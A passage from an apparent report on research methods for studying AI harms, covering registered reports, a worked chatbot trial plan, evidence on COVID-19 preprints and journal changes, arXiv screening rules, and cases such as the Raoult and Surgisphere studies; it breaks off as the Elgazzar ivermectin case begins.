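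The 4% rate of unsupported hypotheses in ordinary papers is too low, whether or not registered reports test riskier ideas or have more careful authors. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had 80% power, 20% of the studies would fail to support their hypothesis. Ordinary papers must therefore be leaving out or reworking many failures. The comparisons cannot establish how much of that problem registered reports remove.

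The evidence on reproducibility is weaker. Obels, Lakens and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Open Data and Computational Reproducibility in Registered Reports in Psychology*, ran the authors' code on the shared data from 36 registered reports and obtained the same main results for 21 of them (58%). In an earlier study of 35 papers in the journal Cognition, other researchers reproduced the main results of 11 (31%) without the authors' help, but they wrote their own code. The 36 reports were also the only ones, out of 62, whose authors had shared both data and code. If the other 26 count as failures, the rate for registered reports falls to 34%.

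Researchers also rate registered reports more highly. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 353 researchers assessed 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria. They scored the methods before seeing the results. Registered reports had higher average scores on all 19 criteria, with large differences for rigour and small ones for novelty. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which partly answers the objection about careful authors. But the Center for Open Science promotes the format, and its staff helped lead the study.

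Disappointingly, O'Mahony found that registered reports did not state their hypotheses more clearly than ordinary papers, even though reviewers had examined them in advance. A vague hypothesis leaves the authors room to decide afterwards whether the data support it.

A randomised trial would separate the effect of the format from differences between the researchers who choose it and those who don't. In a trial set up by the Center for Open Science, described in *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports*, researchers who want early access to a survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries can agree to be randomly assigned to submit either a registered report or only a preregistration. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of research in psychology, concluded that the evidence is still limited, especially on how well the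 review process works.

### How much time Stage 1 review adds

Chambers and Tzavella acknowledge that ordinary Stage 1 review usually delays the start of a study by several months. Studies that need detailed ethics approval can wait even longer, because the journal and the ethics committee may each insist on approving the exact plan, so a change that one requests goes back to the other. In Allen and Mehler's experience, the extra work of preregistration and registered reports can easily double the length of a project.

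Authors recover some of that time at the end. Cortex rejects about 90% of its regular articles, but only about 10% of registered reports at Stage 1 and none at Stage 2, according to *Editorial Perspective*. Researchers with an accepted plan therefore don't have to submit a finished paper to one journal after another. The Center for Open Science says it lacks strong evidence on whether the format lengthens or shortens projects overall.

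For a regulator waiting for evidence, the time a registered report saves at the end doesn't make up for the delay at the start. Researchers can post their results as a preprint as soon as they finish the analysis, whichever format they use, so starting the study later means the regulator sees the results later.

### The Royal Society's rapid scheme

In March 2020 the journal Royal Society Open Science tried to remove most of this delay for research on COVID-19. It aimed to complete the first Stage 1 review within seven days, according to the Royal Society. The journal recruited reviewers in advance who promised to respond within 24 to 48 hours, gave authors a template that linked each hypothesis to its analysis, and waived its fees. By mid-April more than 700 people had volunteered to review. Four reviewers and two editors had assessed each of the first two accepted plans within seven days,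 according to Nature Index's *Rapid Registered Reports initiative aims to stop coronavirus researchers following false leads* (2020).

Chambers and Dunn, who ran the scheme, reviewed its record after two and a half years. The journal had received 19 submissions and accepted 15 in principle. It had rejected three, and its authors had withdrawn the other. Two-thirds of the 15 had become finished papers. The median review time for both stages together was 28 days, compared with about 125 days for the journal's regular articles.

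The 28 days cover only review, not the time to write the plan, get ethics approval, recruit people, and collect and analyse data. The median also covers only the ten or so finished papers. Some of the other five teams may have given up or still been working.

The comparison with 125 days also favours the scheme, because reviewers of regular articles had not promised to respond within two days, and in 2020 many scientists were eager to help with the pandemic. The scheme saved time by reducing the wait for reviews, and the journal could probably have shortened its ordinary reviews in similar ways.

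Nineteen submissions are too few to say much about quality or acceptance rates. The 79% acceptance rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 91%. It is also unclear how the scheme would have coped with more submissions, since the journal handled only 19 plans in two and a half years, a tiny share of the research on COVID-19. Nearly 1,000 people offered to review, about 50 for every submission.

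An AI-harm scheme could not expect 1,000 volunteers, but with four reviewers per plan, 19 plans would need only 76 reviews. A few dozen people willing to keep some days free could do these over two years. Together they would need to cover statistics, psychology, machine learning and children's welfare, and none could have ties to the company whose product they were assessing.

### Adapting the format to AI

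Once a journal has accepted a plan, authors can make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval. This is awkward for research on a product that may change every week, so the plan should cover the likely changes. It should specify the exact model version, how the team will record the version each participant uses, and what the team will do if the developer updates or withdraws that version. The team can then follow an approved rule when a change comes, without having to ask for a new one.

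Publishing the plan early could also alert the developer, who might change the feature for the length of the trial. Journals can let authors register the plan under a temporary embargo, which keeps the dated record but hides the details until data collection ends.

The easiest way to save time is to get most of the plan reviewed before anyone needs it, as with the standing protocol described in the previous section. Researchers have used shared, pre-reviewed procedures on a large scale. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports attempts to replicate 274 published claims, using plans that reviewers assessed in advance under one standard procedure. About 55% of the claims replicated.

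Without a template, authors can still avoid waiting while editors look for reviewers. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service run by researchers, reviews both stages independently of journals. Authors can then publish in any participating journal without further review. Under its scheduled track, authors first send a short outline, and the editors book reviewers for a date some weeks ahead. The authors write the full plan in the meantime.

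Many questions about AI harm concern data that already exist, such as conversation logs or school records. Reviewers can still judge a study of such data without seeing its results, which is called results-blind review. The authors finish the research but first submit the paper without its findings. Review then doesn't delay the research, but reviewers cannot improve the design, and the authors may already have p-hacked the results. Preregistering the study before opening the data protects better against p-hacking.

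Researchers who request private data under the EU's Digital Services Act could get through an ordinary Stage 1 review during the long wait for access, before they have seen the data. The only extra work would be writing the plan earlier. Regulators could also copy an incentive from the survey in the Center for Open Science's trial, which gives researchers immediate access if they submit a plan and makes everyone else wait a year.

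### Testing ChatGPT with a published plan

*From COVID Crisis to ChatGPT* describes how a team at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health had to choose between a careful plan and being first. The team wanted to know whether ChatGPT could assess risk of bias in medical trials as well as trained reviewers. It planned to take 100 trials that people had already assessed, use 25 to find the best prompt, and test that prompt once on the other 75. It posted its protocol as a preprint and submitted it to a journal for review.

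While the team followed its plan, others published studies of the same question, generally without plans. Some reported excellent agreement between ChatGPT and human reviewers, and others reported the opposite. The team thinks some of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from researchers changing their methods after seeing the data.

Trying many prompts is an easy way to p-hack an AI study. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time with any of 20 prompts, and a researcher tries them all on the same 75 trials. If the errors under different prompts were unrelated, the highest-scoring prompt would get about 89% on average, by luck. In practice the errors overlap, so the inflation is smaller. Testing the chosen prompt on 75 other trials that weren't used for tuning removes the problem.

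The Norwegian study measured how well AI performs a task, not harm, and its journal reviewed the protocol without promising to publish the results. But a harm study would face the same competition. The team wants journals to review plans quickly and guarantee rapid publication of the results. It also suggests that funders pay in instalments that depend on a published protocol, which would reward the researchers who currently risk being overtaken.

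### A plan for a chatbot study, with dates

Suppose a team wants to test whether a chatbot's memory feature makes users lonelier. It already has funding and a panel of people who use the feature and have agreed to take part in studies. It will ask a randomly chosen half of them to switch the feature off for four weeks. The single main outcome is their score on a loneliness questionnaire at the end, adjusted for their score at the start.

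Journals often require registered reports to have 90% power. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the team needs 268 people per group if the two scores have a correlation of 0.7. If it expects 15% to drop out, it should enrol about 630 people in all. It will also measure sleep, time with friends, emotional dependence and problematic use, and test each at a significance level of 1.25% instead of 5%.

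The plan sets out in advance what the team will conclude:

- If the 95% range for the difference lies entirely above zero, the feature makes users lonelier.
- If the 90% range lies entirely below 0.2, the team has ruled out an effect that large. The trial has about a 94% chance of reaching this conclusion if the feature has no effect.
- If neither is true, the result is inconclusive, and the team will not describe it as evidence of safety.

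The plan also covers changes to the product.

| Event | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model for everyone on the same day | Continues, records the date, and reports the effect of a changing product |
| The developer updates it for only some users | Keeps everyone in the main analysis, then repeats it for people who had the same version throughout |
| The developer withdraws the feature before half of the participants finish | Stops and reports the trial as inconclusive |
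| The developer withdraws it after half finish | Analyses those who finished and reports the lower power, which is about 63% at the halfway point |

The schedule uses scheduled review and assumes that the ethics committee works on the same draft as the reviewers.

| Date (2027) | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The team sends an outline to Peer Community in Registered Reports, and the editors book reviewers for the week of 8 February |
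| 11 January to 5 February | The team writes the plan and tests its analysis code on simulated data |
| 8 February | The team submits the plan to the reviewers and the ethics committee |
| 12 February | Reviewers return their comments |
| 19 February | The team submits a revised plan |
| 26 February | The editors give in-principle acceptance, the ethics committee approves the same version, and the team registers it under embargo |
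| 1 to 12 March | Participants join and learn which group they are in |
| 9 April | The last participants finish |
| 16 April | The team posts its results as a preprint, lifts the embargo and submits the Stage 2 paper |
| 14 May | The paper passes Stage 2 review |

The results are public after 95 days, just over three months. In the earlier worked example, a regulator could justify waiting about 3.7 months for a study with 80% power, so these results arrive in time, with little to spare. If Stage 1 review took four months, they would appear in late July, well past the limit. If the team used a pre-reviewed template that took only a week to approve, it could start on 18 January and publish on 5 March.

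The reviewers should also decide at Stage 1 whether 0.2 is a small enough target, before anyone knows which answer suits the company or its critics.

### First reports of a harm

Registered reports are poorly suited to detecting a harm for the first time. When a parent reports that a chatbot encouraged her son to hurt himself, researchers don't yet have a hypothesis to register, and the chat logs may disappear while reviewers consider a study plan. A single authenticated case also needs no significance test, so multiple testing isn't a problem. Chambers and Tzavella say that the format was not designed for purely exploratory research.

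Researchers who search systematically for unknown harms face a multiple testing problem. If a regulator tests 200 harmless features for a link with complaints, at the 5% significance level, about ten will look dangerous by chance. The regulator should test each of these links again in a new study with new data, and a registered report suits that second study well.

Counting a harm that people have already reported falls between these cases. The researchers who measured Grok's sexualised images could not have waited even a week for review, because the images were disappearing from X. But they could have spent an hour writing down what counted as "sexualised", whose images they would include and how they would check the classifier, and then registered that page before drawing the sample. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and the New York Times would probably still have chosen different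 definitions, but readers would have known that neither had chosen its definition after seeing the totals.

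## Releasing results before peer review: the record of pandemic preprints

The chatbot trial planned in the previous section would post its results as a preprint on 16 April and pass its last review on 14 May. Few teams book reviewers in advance, so a typical paper spends months in review, and a regulator who reads the preprint has to decide whether to use it or wait for the journal version. The best evidence on this choice comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists posted tens of thousands of preprints, and many later came out in journals, so other researchers could compare the two versions.

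By the end of October 2020, scientists had released more than 125,000 papers on COVID-19, about 30,000 of them preprints, according to *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021). During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, they posted ten Ebola preprints to bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. Its sister server for medicine, medRxiv, takes about five days to post a paper. Its screeners check that a submission is research and that posting it would not endanger the public, but they do not judge whether the findings are right.

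A preprint can mislead because it contains a mistake that reviewers would have caught, or because the study is too small or too biased to answer its question. Waiting for review helps with the first problem, but a study with the second is just as weak when a journal publishes it six months later.

### What changed between preprint and journal

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprints, 87 of them about COVID-19, with the journal articles that followed. Four readers graded every change in the abstracts. They found a discrete change in a main conclusion in 15 of the COVID-19 abstracts (17.2%) and seven of the others (7.2%). Only one article contradicted its preprint. More than half of the abstracts had smaller changes that slightly altered, strengthened or softened a conclusion.

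The gap between the two groups was ten points, but with so few papers, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 points.

Brierley and colleagues point out that the 17.2% also does not measure what peer reviewers corrected. Authors also revise papers because they have collected more data or because a colleague has noticed something, and the most common change in these abstracts was a new finding. Some preprints had also already been reviewed. In a survey of bioRxiv users, 86% said they had posted before receiving reviews from their first-choice journal, and some of the others had posted after responding to reviewers or being rejected.

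The main results of randomised trials changed less between preprint and journal. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) followed 152 trials that appeared as preprints in 2021. By October 2022, journals had published 119 of them, after a median of 186 days. The preprint and journal versions differed in 65 of the 119 trials (55%), usually in which secondary outcomes, subgroups or extra analyses they reported. The result for the main outcome differed in 33 trials, but the estimated effect typically changed by about 1% or less.

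In two trials, the conclusion changed between the preprint and the journal article. One team first reported a benefit, withdrew the preprint after finding errors in the analysis, and reported no benefit in the journal. In the other trial, the preprint reported no benefit, but the article reported one after the authors changed their statistical method. The reviewers may have had good reasons to ask for the new method, but preregistration is meant to expose changes of method that turn a negative result into a positive one. The journal version is therefore not always more trustworthy than the preprint.

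A journal article can also leave out outcomes that its preprint reported. In *Cross-sectional study of preprints and final journal publications from COVID-19 studies*, Bero, Lawrence and colleagues compared 67 pairs of preprints and articles. In eight pairs the preprint included an outcome that the article left out, and in 15 the article included one that the preprint lacked. In a study of AI harm, the omitted outcome might be the harm itself, which is a good reason to keep the preprint online after the article appears.

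### Why the counts of changed conclusions differ

Published estimates of how often preprints change their conclusions range from 2% to 24%, mostly because researchers have counted different things. The highest figure comes from Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*. They examined 139 studies that had appeared in more than one version and counted a change whenever the abstract moved between a positive, neutral and negative verdict, or started or stopped expressing uncertainty. A change from "the drug works" to "the drug might work" therefore counted. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* covers 547 clinical studies that first appeared in September 2020 and counts a change only when the overall interpretation differed.

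| Comparison | Papers | What counted as a changed conclusion | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 139 studies of COVID-19 measures, to August 2020 | A different verdict, or a change in whether the abstract expressed uncertainty | 24% |
| Brierley and colleagues | 184 pairs, to April 2020 | A discrete change in a main conclusion | 17.2% (COVID-19), 7.2% (other) |
| *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* | 547 pairs, first posted September 2020 | A different overall interpretation | 4% |
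| Bai and colleagues | 119 trial pairs, first posted 2021 | A benefit became no benefit, or the reverse | 2% |

The strict definitions agree fairly well. If Brierley and colleagues had counted only contradictions, their figure would have been 0.5%.

The type and date of the studies matter too. The two higher figures come from the first months of the pandemic and include many observational studies, which leave researchers more choices in the analysis. Oikonomidi and colleagues also compared earlier and later versions of the same preprint, so some of the changes they counted happened before any journal was involved. A third of the changes in results coincided with a change in sample size, which suggests authors were often adding patients to a study still under way.

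A regulator who wants to know whether a feature is harmful should care most about the strict figures, because a reversal could change her decision, while a shift from "causes" to "may cause" alters her estimate only a little.

### Preprints that never reached a journal

All of these comparisons are limited to preprints that later appeared in journals, and those are probably better than the rest. When Brierley and colleagues drew their sample, only 4.0% of the early COVID-19 preprints had been published in a journal. Those papers took a median of 19 days to be published, which is unusually fast.

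Later studies followed preprints for longer and found more of them published in journals, but the unpublished ones still differed from the rest. Bai and colleagues found that trials with a low risk of bias reached a journal at about three times the rate of those with a high risk. Journals did not clearly favour trials with positive results, which is somewhat reassuring.

Of the 152 trials, 33 had no journal article by the end of the study, so the share of preprints with a wrong conclusion is uncertain. It would be about 1% if journals would have overturned none of the 33, and 23% if they would have overturned all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the finding that only 2% changed covers just the trials that were published in journals.

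Research on spin shows how much of the apparent benefit of peer review comes from selection. Spin is wording that makes a result look better than the numbers support, such as stressing a favourable secondary outcome when the main one showed no benefit. *An Analysis of the History, Content, and Spin of Abstracts*, by Spungen, Burton and colleagues, examined the abstracts of COVID-19 trials that appeared on medRxiv between March 2020 and December 2021. The raters saw all the abstracts in the same format, so they could not tell preprints from journal articles. CIDRAP's *Preprint COVID-19 studies subject to more 'spin' during pandemic* gives the results for 236 preprints, 182 of which had been published in a journal.

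| | Preprints that never reached a journal | Preprints that later did | Their journal versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin in the conclusion | 65.3% | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| Result for the main outcome in the abstract | 30.7% | 53.4% | 57.8% |

The journal versions had about 31 percentage points less spin than the unpublished preprints. But 24 of those points were the difference between the preprints that were later published and those that were not, before any journal had edited them. Editing and review account for fewer than seven. Bero and colleagues also found that spin mostly survived publication. Of their 67 pairs of preprints and articles, 23 had spin in both versions, five only in the preprint, and two only in the article.

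*Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, which covers trials from the first half of 2020, found that a trial's main outcome matched its entry in a public registry in 43% of journal articles but only 25% of preprints. The paper attributes the difference to peer review. Peer review may explain some of it, but journals could produce the same gap by accepting the more carefully reported trials. *Assessment and Comparison of Preprints and Peer-Reviewed Publications of Reporting Characteristics*, by Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, compared 78 preprints of trials with their peer-reviewed versions and found no major improvement in reporting.

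Selection by journals is still useful to readers. A regulator has some reason to trust a trial less if it hasn't reached a journal after a year, though a third of the COVID-19 drug trials that first appeared as preprints hadn't done so by then.

### What readers lose by ignoring preprints

Readers who waited for preprints to reach a journal would have missed many trials of COVID-19 drugs for months. By August 2021, 101 of the 356 randomised trials of drugs to treat or prevent the disease were available only as preprints. Half of the trials first released as preprints still had no journal article six months later.

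Doctors seldom rely on one trial. Reviewers combine several into a pooled estimate, an average that gives more weight to the more precise trials. Reviewers pooled the evidence on eight drug uses with and without the unpublished preprints. The two estimates differed in direction in only two of 60 comparisons of deaths or ventilator use. The reviewers' rating of how certain the evidence was differed in nine comparisons, and was higher with the preprints in four and lower in five.

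Preprints can strengthen the evidence for a useful treatment, though they can also mislead. After six months of research on interleukin-6 blockers, a group of anti-inflammatory drugs, journal articles alone gave low-certainty evidence that the drugs reduced deaths. Including preprints raised the certainty to moderate.

The opposite happened with steroids. One month after the first trial result, the only journal article covered 5,418 patients and suggested that steroids kept about 43 in every 1,000 off a ventilator. Adding one preprint wiped out that estimate, even though it contributed only 54 patients. The method used to pool the trials allows for differences in the true effect between them, so a tiny trial that disagrees with a huge one counts for more than its size would suggest, and peer review would not have made the trial bigger.

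Journals also published some of the worst papers. Four of the 356 trials were later retracted, three over suspected fabrication or falsification and one over an error in the analysis. Three of the four had been published in journals. Four retractions are too few to show that preprints are safer, particularly because preprint servers may be less likely than journals to investigate a suspicious paper.

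### How good the papers were

The reviewers judged nearly two thirds of the 356 drug trials to be at high risk of bias, mainly because patients and staff knew who was receiving the drug. This matters less when the outcome is death than when it is how patients say they feel.

Peer-reviewed papers about COVID-19 were also weaker than usual. In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, Jung, Di Santo and colleagues matched each of 539 peer-reviewed COVID-19 papers from the first months of 2020 with a paper from the year before that had the same type of design and appeared in the same journal. COVID-19 studies that followed a group of patients over time scored an average of 5.8 out of 8 for quality, compared with 7.1 for the earlier papers, and 56% followed the patients for long enough, compared with 93%. Among studies of diagnostic tests, 23% of the COVID-19 papers had a low risk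 of bias, compared with 45% of the earlier ones. Journals accepted the COVID-19 papers after a median of 13 days, compared with 110 for the earlier papers.

The most selective journals had the same problem. Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Following the science?*, rated the risk of bias in 165 papers published during the first wave in the BMJ, JAMA, the Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine. The risk was low in a third of the COVID-19 papers, compared with 73% of the rest. Median follow-up was four weeks in the COVID-19 papers and a year in the others. Seven of the 54 COVID-19 papers later needed a retraction or a major correction, while none of the others did.

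Some of this is forgivable, because the first papers on a new disease can only describe a few patients over a few weeks. But the gap remained when Quinn and colleagues accounted for the type of study, and it also appeared among randomised trials alone, although only six of those were about COVID-19.

Haste does not seem to have made the statistics in COVID-19 preprints less accurate. *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints*, a registered report, found that about 9–10% of statistics were inconsistent both in COVID-19 preprints and in preprints on other subjects. Haste seems instead to have led to shorter follow-up and missing comparison groups, which researchers cannot fix when they write up a study.

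### Weak design or early release

Most of the evidence suggests that weak design did more damage than early release. The peer-reviewed papers were weak too, the results of most trials changed little between preprint and article, and reviewers cannot lengthen a study that has already finished. In the 74 drug trials with both a preprint and an article, extra detail in the article changed the overall risk-of-bias rating of only one.

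Early release and fast review overlap, and journals were reviewing very quickly in 2020. Jung and colleagues found that 34% of the COVID-19 papers accepted in less than the median 13 days scored well on quality, compared with 46% of those that took longer. Slower review might have stopped some of the weak papers. But editors can also accept a short case series quickly because there is little in it to check, so fast review may not have caused the lower scores.

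The unpublished preprints may also have been much worse than the published ones, and nobody has checked their conclusions against a better version. A seriously flawed study also does more harm when it is widely read than when only two reviewers see it. In April 2020, small preprints suggesting that smoking protected people against COVID-19 attracted wide press coverage, and France limited sales of nicotine patches and gum to prevent a run on them.

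The threshold rule roughly shows the relative size of the two problems. For the regulator in the earlier example, a significant result from a sound study raised the probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.87. If the study is a preprint, and 17% of such preprints contain a mistake that makes them worthless, her probability should rise to 0.77. If only 2% are worthless, it should rise to 0.86.

If the study has passed peer review but is so badly designed that it raises a false alarm 30% of the time, her probability should rise only to 0.53. The 30% is invented, but a study that compares lonely heavy users with contented light ones could easily raise false alarms more often. On these numbers, the weak design reduces her confidence by 34 percentage points, compared with between 1 and 10 for the lack of review.

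Any of these probabilities would justify the mild measures discussed earlier. The difference matters for a drastic measure, such as a ban that, if mistaken, would do twice as much damage as the harm it was meant to prevent. Such a ban is justified only above a probability of 0.67, which the sound preprint exceeds and the badly designed article does not.

Waiting for the journal would also lead to a large expected loss. At a probability of 0.86, each month of doing nothing adds an expected loss of about 7.2, so the median wait of 186 days would add about 44. Acting immediately has an expected loss of less than 3. The regulator could instead pay three experts to review the preprint within a week, and the delay would add an expected loss of about 1.7. A week is realistic if the regulator has a list of willing reviewers, as Royal Society Open Science did. She would also see the reviews, which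 journals seldom share. Brierley and colleagues found published reviews for only 3.4% of the COVID-19 articles in their sample.

### Preprints in AI research

Doctors had to get used to preprints in 2020, but AI researchers already relied on them. Most post their papers to arXiv, a free repository, by the time they submit them to a conference. Faster release would therefore save less time in AI than it did in medicine. In the sample of language-model papers described at the start, posting on the day of submission would remove less than a third of the typical delay between a model's release and the published article, because the rest of the delay occurs before the paper is ready to post.

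There is less evidence on how AI papers change in review. Brierley and colleagues cite an analysis by Klein and colleagues, which compared preprints on arXiv and bioRxiv with the published versions and concluded that papers change very little. But that analysis measured how similar the text was, and Brierley and colleagues saw abstracts whose main conclusion had changed even though few of the words had. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence that a paper's conclusions stayed the same.

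An AI conference's decision to accept or reject a paper is also weak evidence of the paper's quality. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If they had decided at random, they would have disagreed about roughly 35%. Such a decision should therefore change a regulator's trust in a study only slightly.

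Unlike medical reviewers during the pandemic, reviewers of AI papers may also find that the developer has withdrawn the tested version of the model by the time they read the paper. They can then check the reasoning but not repeat the test. If a team posts its results within days of finishing the tests, other researchers have a better chance of reproducing them while the model is still available.

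Companies publish many of their findings without submitting them to a journal or preprint server. OpenAI published its estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning on its own website, so the estimate did not go through even the basic checks of a preprint server. If a medical trial has no journal article after a year, that is a mild warning about the trial. The lack of an article means very little for a company's report, because the company may never have wanted one. A regulator has to judge such a report by its contents, or require the company to send it to reviewers whom the company did not choose.

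### Screening at arXiv

Language models have made it easy to produce a paper that looks competent, so screeners can no longer treat careful prose as a small sign of effort.

On 31 October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. It said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, that language models had made them quick to write, and that most were little more than annotated bibliographies. In January 2026 arXiv also made it harder for newcomers to post. Previously they needed only an email address from a university or research institute. A newcomer now also needs to have co-authored an earlier arXiv paper in the same field, or has to find an established author to vouch for them.

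The endorsement rule filters by author and the other rule by type of paper, so neither checks whether a finding is true. The rules will probably keep out a lot of machine-written filler, but they still allow a weak experiment by someone with a publication record.

arXiv's rules also make it harder to share some research on AI harms quickly. Original studies are exempt from the 2025 rule, so a trial of a chatbot feature can still go online in days. But a team that spends two weeks summarising twenty studies of dependence on chatbots has to get the summary through a journal or conference first, or post it on a server for psychology or medicine, where AI researchers are less likely to see it. A school counsellor who notices a new harm is also unlikely to know someone who can endorse their submission. arXiv could help by letting a few trusted groups, such as the maintainers of incident databases,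 vouch for newcomers.

Peer review is not a reliable way to catch what screeners miss, because reviewers also use language models. The detection company Pangram estimated that language models wrote about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, one of the largest in the field. Such detectors make mistakes, but even if the true share were half that, many authors would have waited months for expert criticism and received reviews written by a language model.

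### What a responsible release contains

In the few days before it posts a preprint, a team can prevent many of the failures seen in pandemic preprints. The table lists what a preprint on an AI harm should include and the problem each item addresses.

| What the preprint includes | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The date, a version number and a notice on the first page that the paper has not been peer reviewed | Readers go on citing old versions. For COVID-19 studies with both versions, a median of 29% of citations went to the preprint (Oikonomidi and colleagues) |
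| The result for the main outcome in the abstract, with its margin of error | Only about half of the preprint abstracts that later reached a journal gave it (CIDRAP) |
| A link to the registered plan, and a list of every departure from it | The main outcome differed from the registry in 49% of trials, and only 15% of those reports said so (Kapp and colleagues) |
| The exact model version, test dates, settings and prompts, with the saved outputs | Nobody can rerun a test on a model that the developer has withdrawn |
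| The data and code, or a reference to a secure archive | Many authors offered their data only on request (Brierley and colleagues) |
| The product, users and period that the conclusion covers | Spin often stretches a result beyond the people in the study |
| Funding, ties to companies, and whether a company read the draft | Readers cannot allow for influence they don't know about |
| A statement that results are interim, if they are | Authors added patients between versions, and the estimates moved |

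Most of this takes a day or two if the team has kept good records. A team that preregistered its study has already written the plan, and one that recorded the model version for each participant already has the log.

The team should also ask two outsiders, a statistician and someone who knows the product, to read the paper before it goes online. They could have 48 hours, and the team could post their comments with the paper. They will miss things in that time, but they would have a reasonable chance of noticing a missing comparison group or a conclusion about AI in general drawn from a test of one chatbot.

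If the finding suggests that people are in danger now, the team should send it to the developer and the regulator a few days before posting it. The team should also tell them the date on which it will publish, whatever they reply, so that the company can't use the advance notice to delay publication. The team should leave out details that would help someone cause the harm, such as the exact prompts that make a chatbot give instructions for self-harm, and share them through a secure archive with the regulator and with researchers who ask for them.

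Journalists will read the preprint too, so the team needs a short, plain-language summary of what the study can't show and what users should do. If a trial finds that a companion chatbot makes people lonelier, some worried parents will immediately take it away from their teenagers. The summary should warn them that suddenly losing the chatbot may distress a teenager who is attached to it, and tell them where to get help.

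## Checking, correcting and combining results after release

Once a preprint is online, anyone can look for mistakes in it. During the pandemic, outsiders found serious faults in some papers within about a week, but took eight months to find them in one influential paper. By the time they found the faults, governments had often acted on the results, and other scientists had included them in their own averages.

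### The French hydroxychloroquine study

On 16 March 2020 a team in Marseille, led by the microbiologist Didier Raoult, released a study of 42 people with COVID-19, 26 of whom received the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. A journal whose editor-in-chief was a co-author accepted the paper the next day and published it on 20 March. After six days, 14 of the 20 treated patients included in the analysis no longer tested positive for the virus, compared with two of the 16 untreated patients.

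The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik published a critique, *Thoughts on the Gautret et al. paper*, in Science Integrity Digest on 24 March 2020. She had read the paper, its table of individual patients and its entry in the EU's trial register. Six treated patients were missing from the results. Three had gone into intensive care, one had died, one had stopped the drug because of nausea and one had left hospital. The trial was registered with tests planned for days 1, 4, 7 and 14, but the paper reported results from day 6. Ten of the untreated patients seemed to have had a different test from the rest.

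If the six missing patients had counted as failures, the drug's success rate would have been 54% instead of 70%, still far above the 13% in the comparison group. Bik links to a reanalysis that restored the four patients who got worse or died and still found a significant difference. The more serious problem was that patients were not randomly assigned. All the treated patients were in Marseille, while the comparison group included people from other hospitals and people who had refused the drug or could not safely take it.

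*COVID-19 therapeutics* (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020) lists what governments did in those weeks. By 19 March Donald Trump was calling the drug a "game changer", and people with lupus, who depend on it, soon faced shortages. France's health minister announced on 23 March that hospital doctors could use it for COVID-19. Italy agreed to pay for it on 27 March, and the US drug regulator authorised emergency use on 28 March. Both decisions came after Bik's critique was online. The US regulator withdrew its authorisation on 15 June, by which time the federal government had distributed 31 million tablets.

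Frits Rosendaal, who reviewed the dispute for the journal, wrote that the results did not justify any conclusion, according to Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has major methodological shortcomings* (2020). The journal left the paper in place. Elsevier, the publisher, retracted it only in December 2024, four years and nine months after publication. Health Policy Watch's *Publisher Retracts Controversial COVID-19 Treatment Study* lists reasons including doubts about ethics approval and patients' consent, and objections from three of the authors. Five other authors disputed the retraction. The paper has nearly 3,200 citations, the second most of any retracted article, according to Prescrire International's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* (2026).

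### The Surgisphere papers

On 22 May 2020 the Lancet published the study that linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher death rate and nearly stopped part of the RECOVERY trial. Its data supposedly covered about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals and came from Surgisphere, an American company with about five employees, whose founder co-wrote the study. The New England Journal of Medicine had published another study based on the company's data earlier that month.

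The World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its international trial on 23 May, a day after the paper was published. France, Italy and Australia suspended recruitment to trials or withdrew permission to use the drug. Britain's regulator also paused a trial of whether the drug prevents infection in hospital staff. The researchers running that trial, based at MORU, a tropical medicine unit in Bangkok run with the University of Oxford, became the paper's most effective critics.

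The statistician James Watson and his colleagues had no access to Surgisphere's data, so they compared its totals with outside information. They asked contacts at the main Australian hospitals, and none had heard of the company. The African figures implied that Surgisphere had captured about 40% of the continent's deaths, Watson said in an interview reproduced in Menzies' *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*. The other paper reported more hospital patients in both Britain and Turkey than those countries had at the time.

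On 28 May the critics published an open letter, which by MORU's count more than 200 people signed. Three of the Lancet authors then commissioned an independent audit. EAN's *Retraction* reports that Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients. The three authors withdrew the paper on 4 June (5 June in some accounts), 13 days after publication, and the New England Journal retracted the other paper about an hour later. WHO resumed its trial, but Britain's regulator kept MORU's trial paused beyond 8 June.

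The peer reviewers had not caught the problem because they never saw the data. An April 2020 preprint on ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, had also relied on the same company's data. Lurie writes in *Beyond the Curve* that Peru recommended the drug partly because of the preprint and later reversed its advice.

### The Elgazzar ivermectin preprint

On 13 November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and five colleagues posted a preprint on Research Square. It reported that, in a 600-person trial, ivermectin greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19 and helped to prevent the disease. The trial was the largest of the drug at the time.

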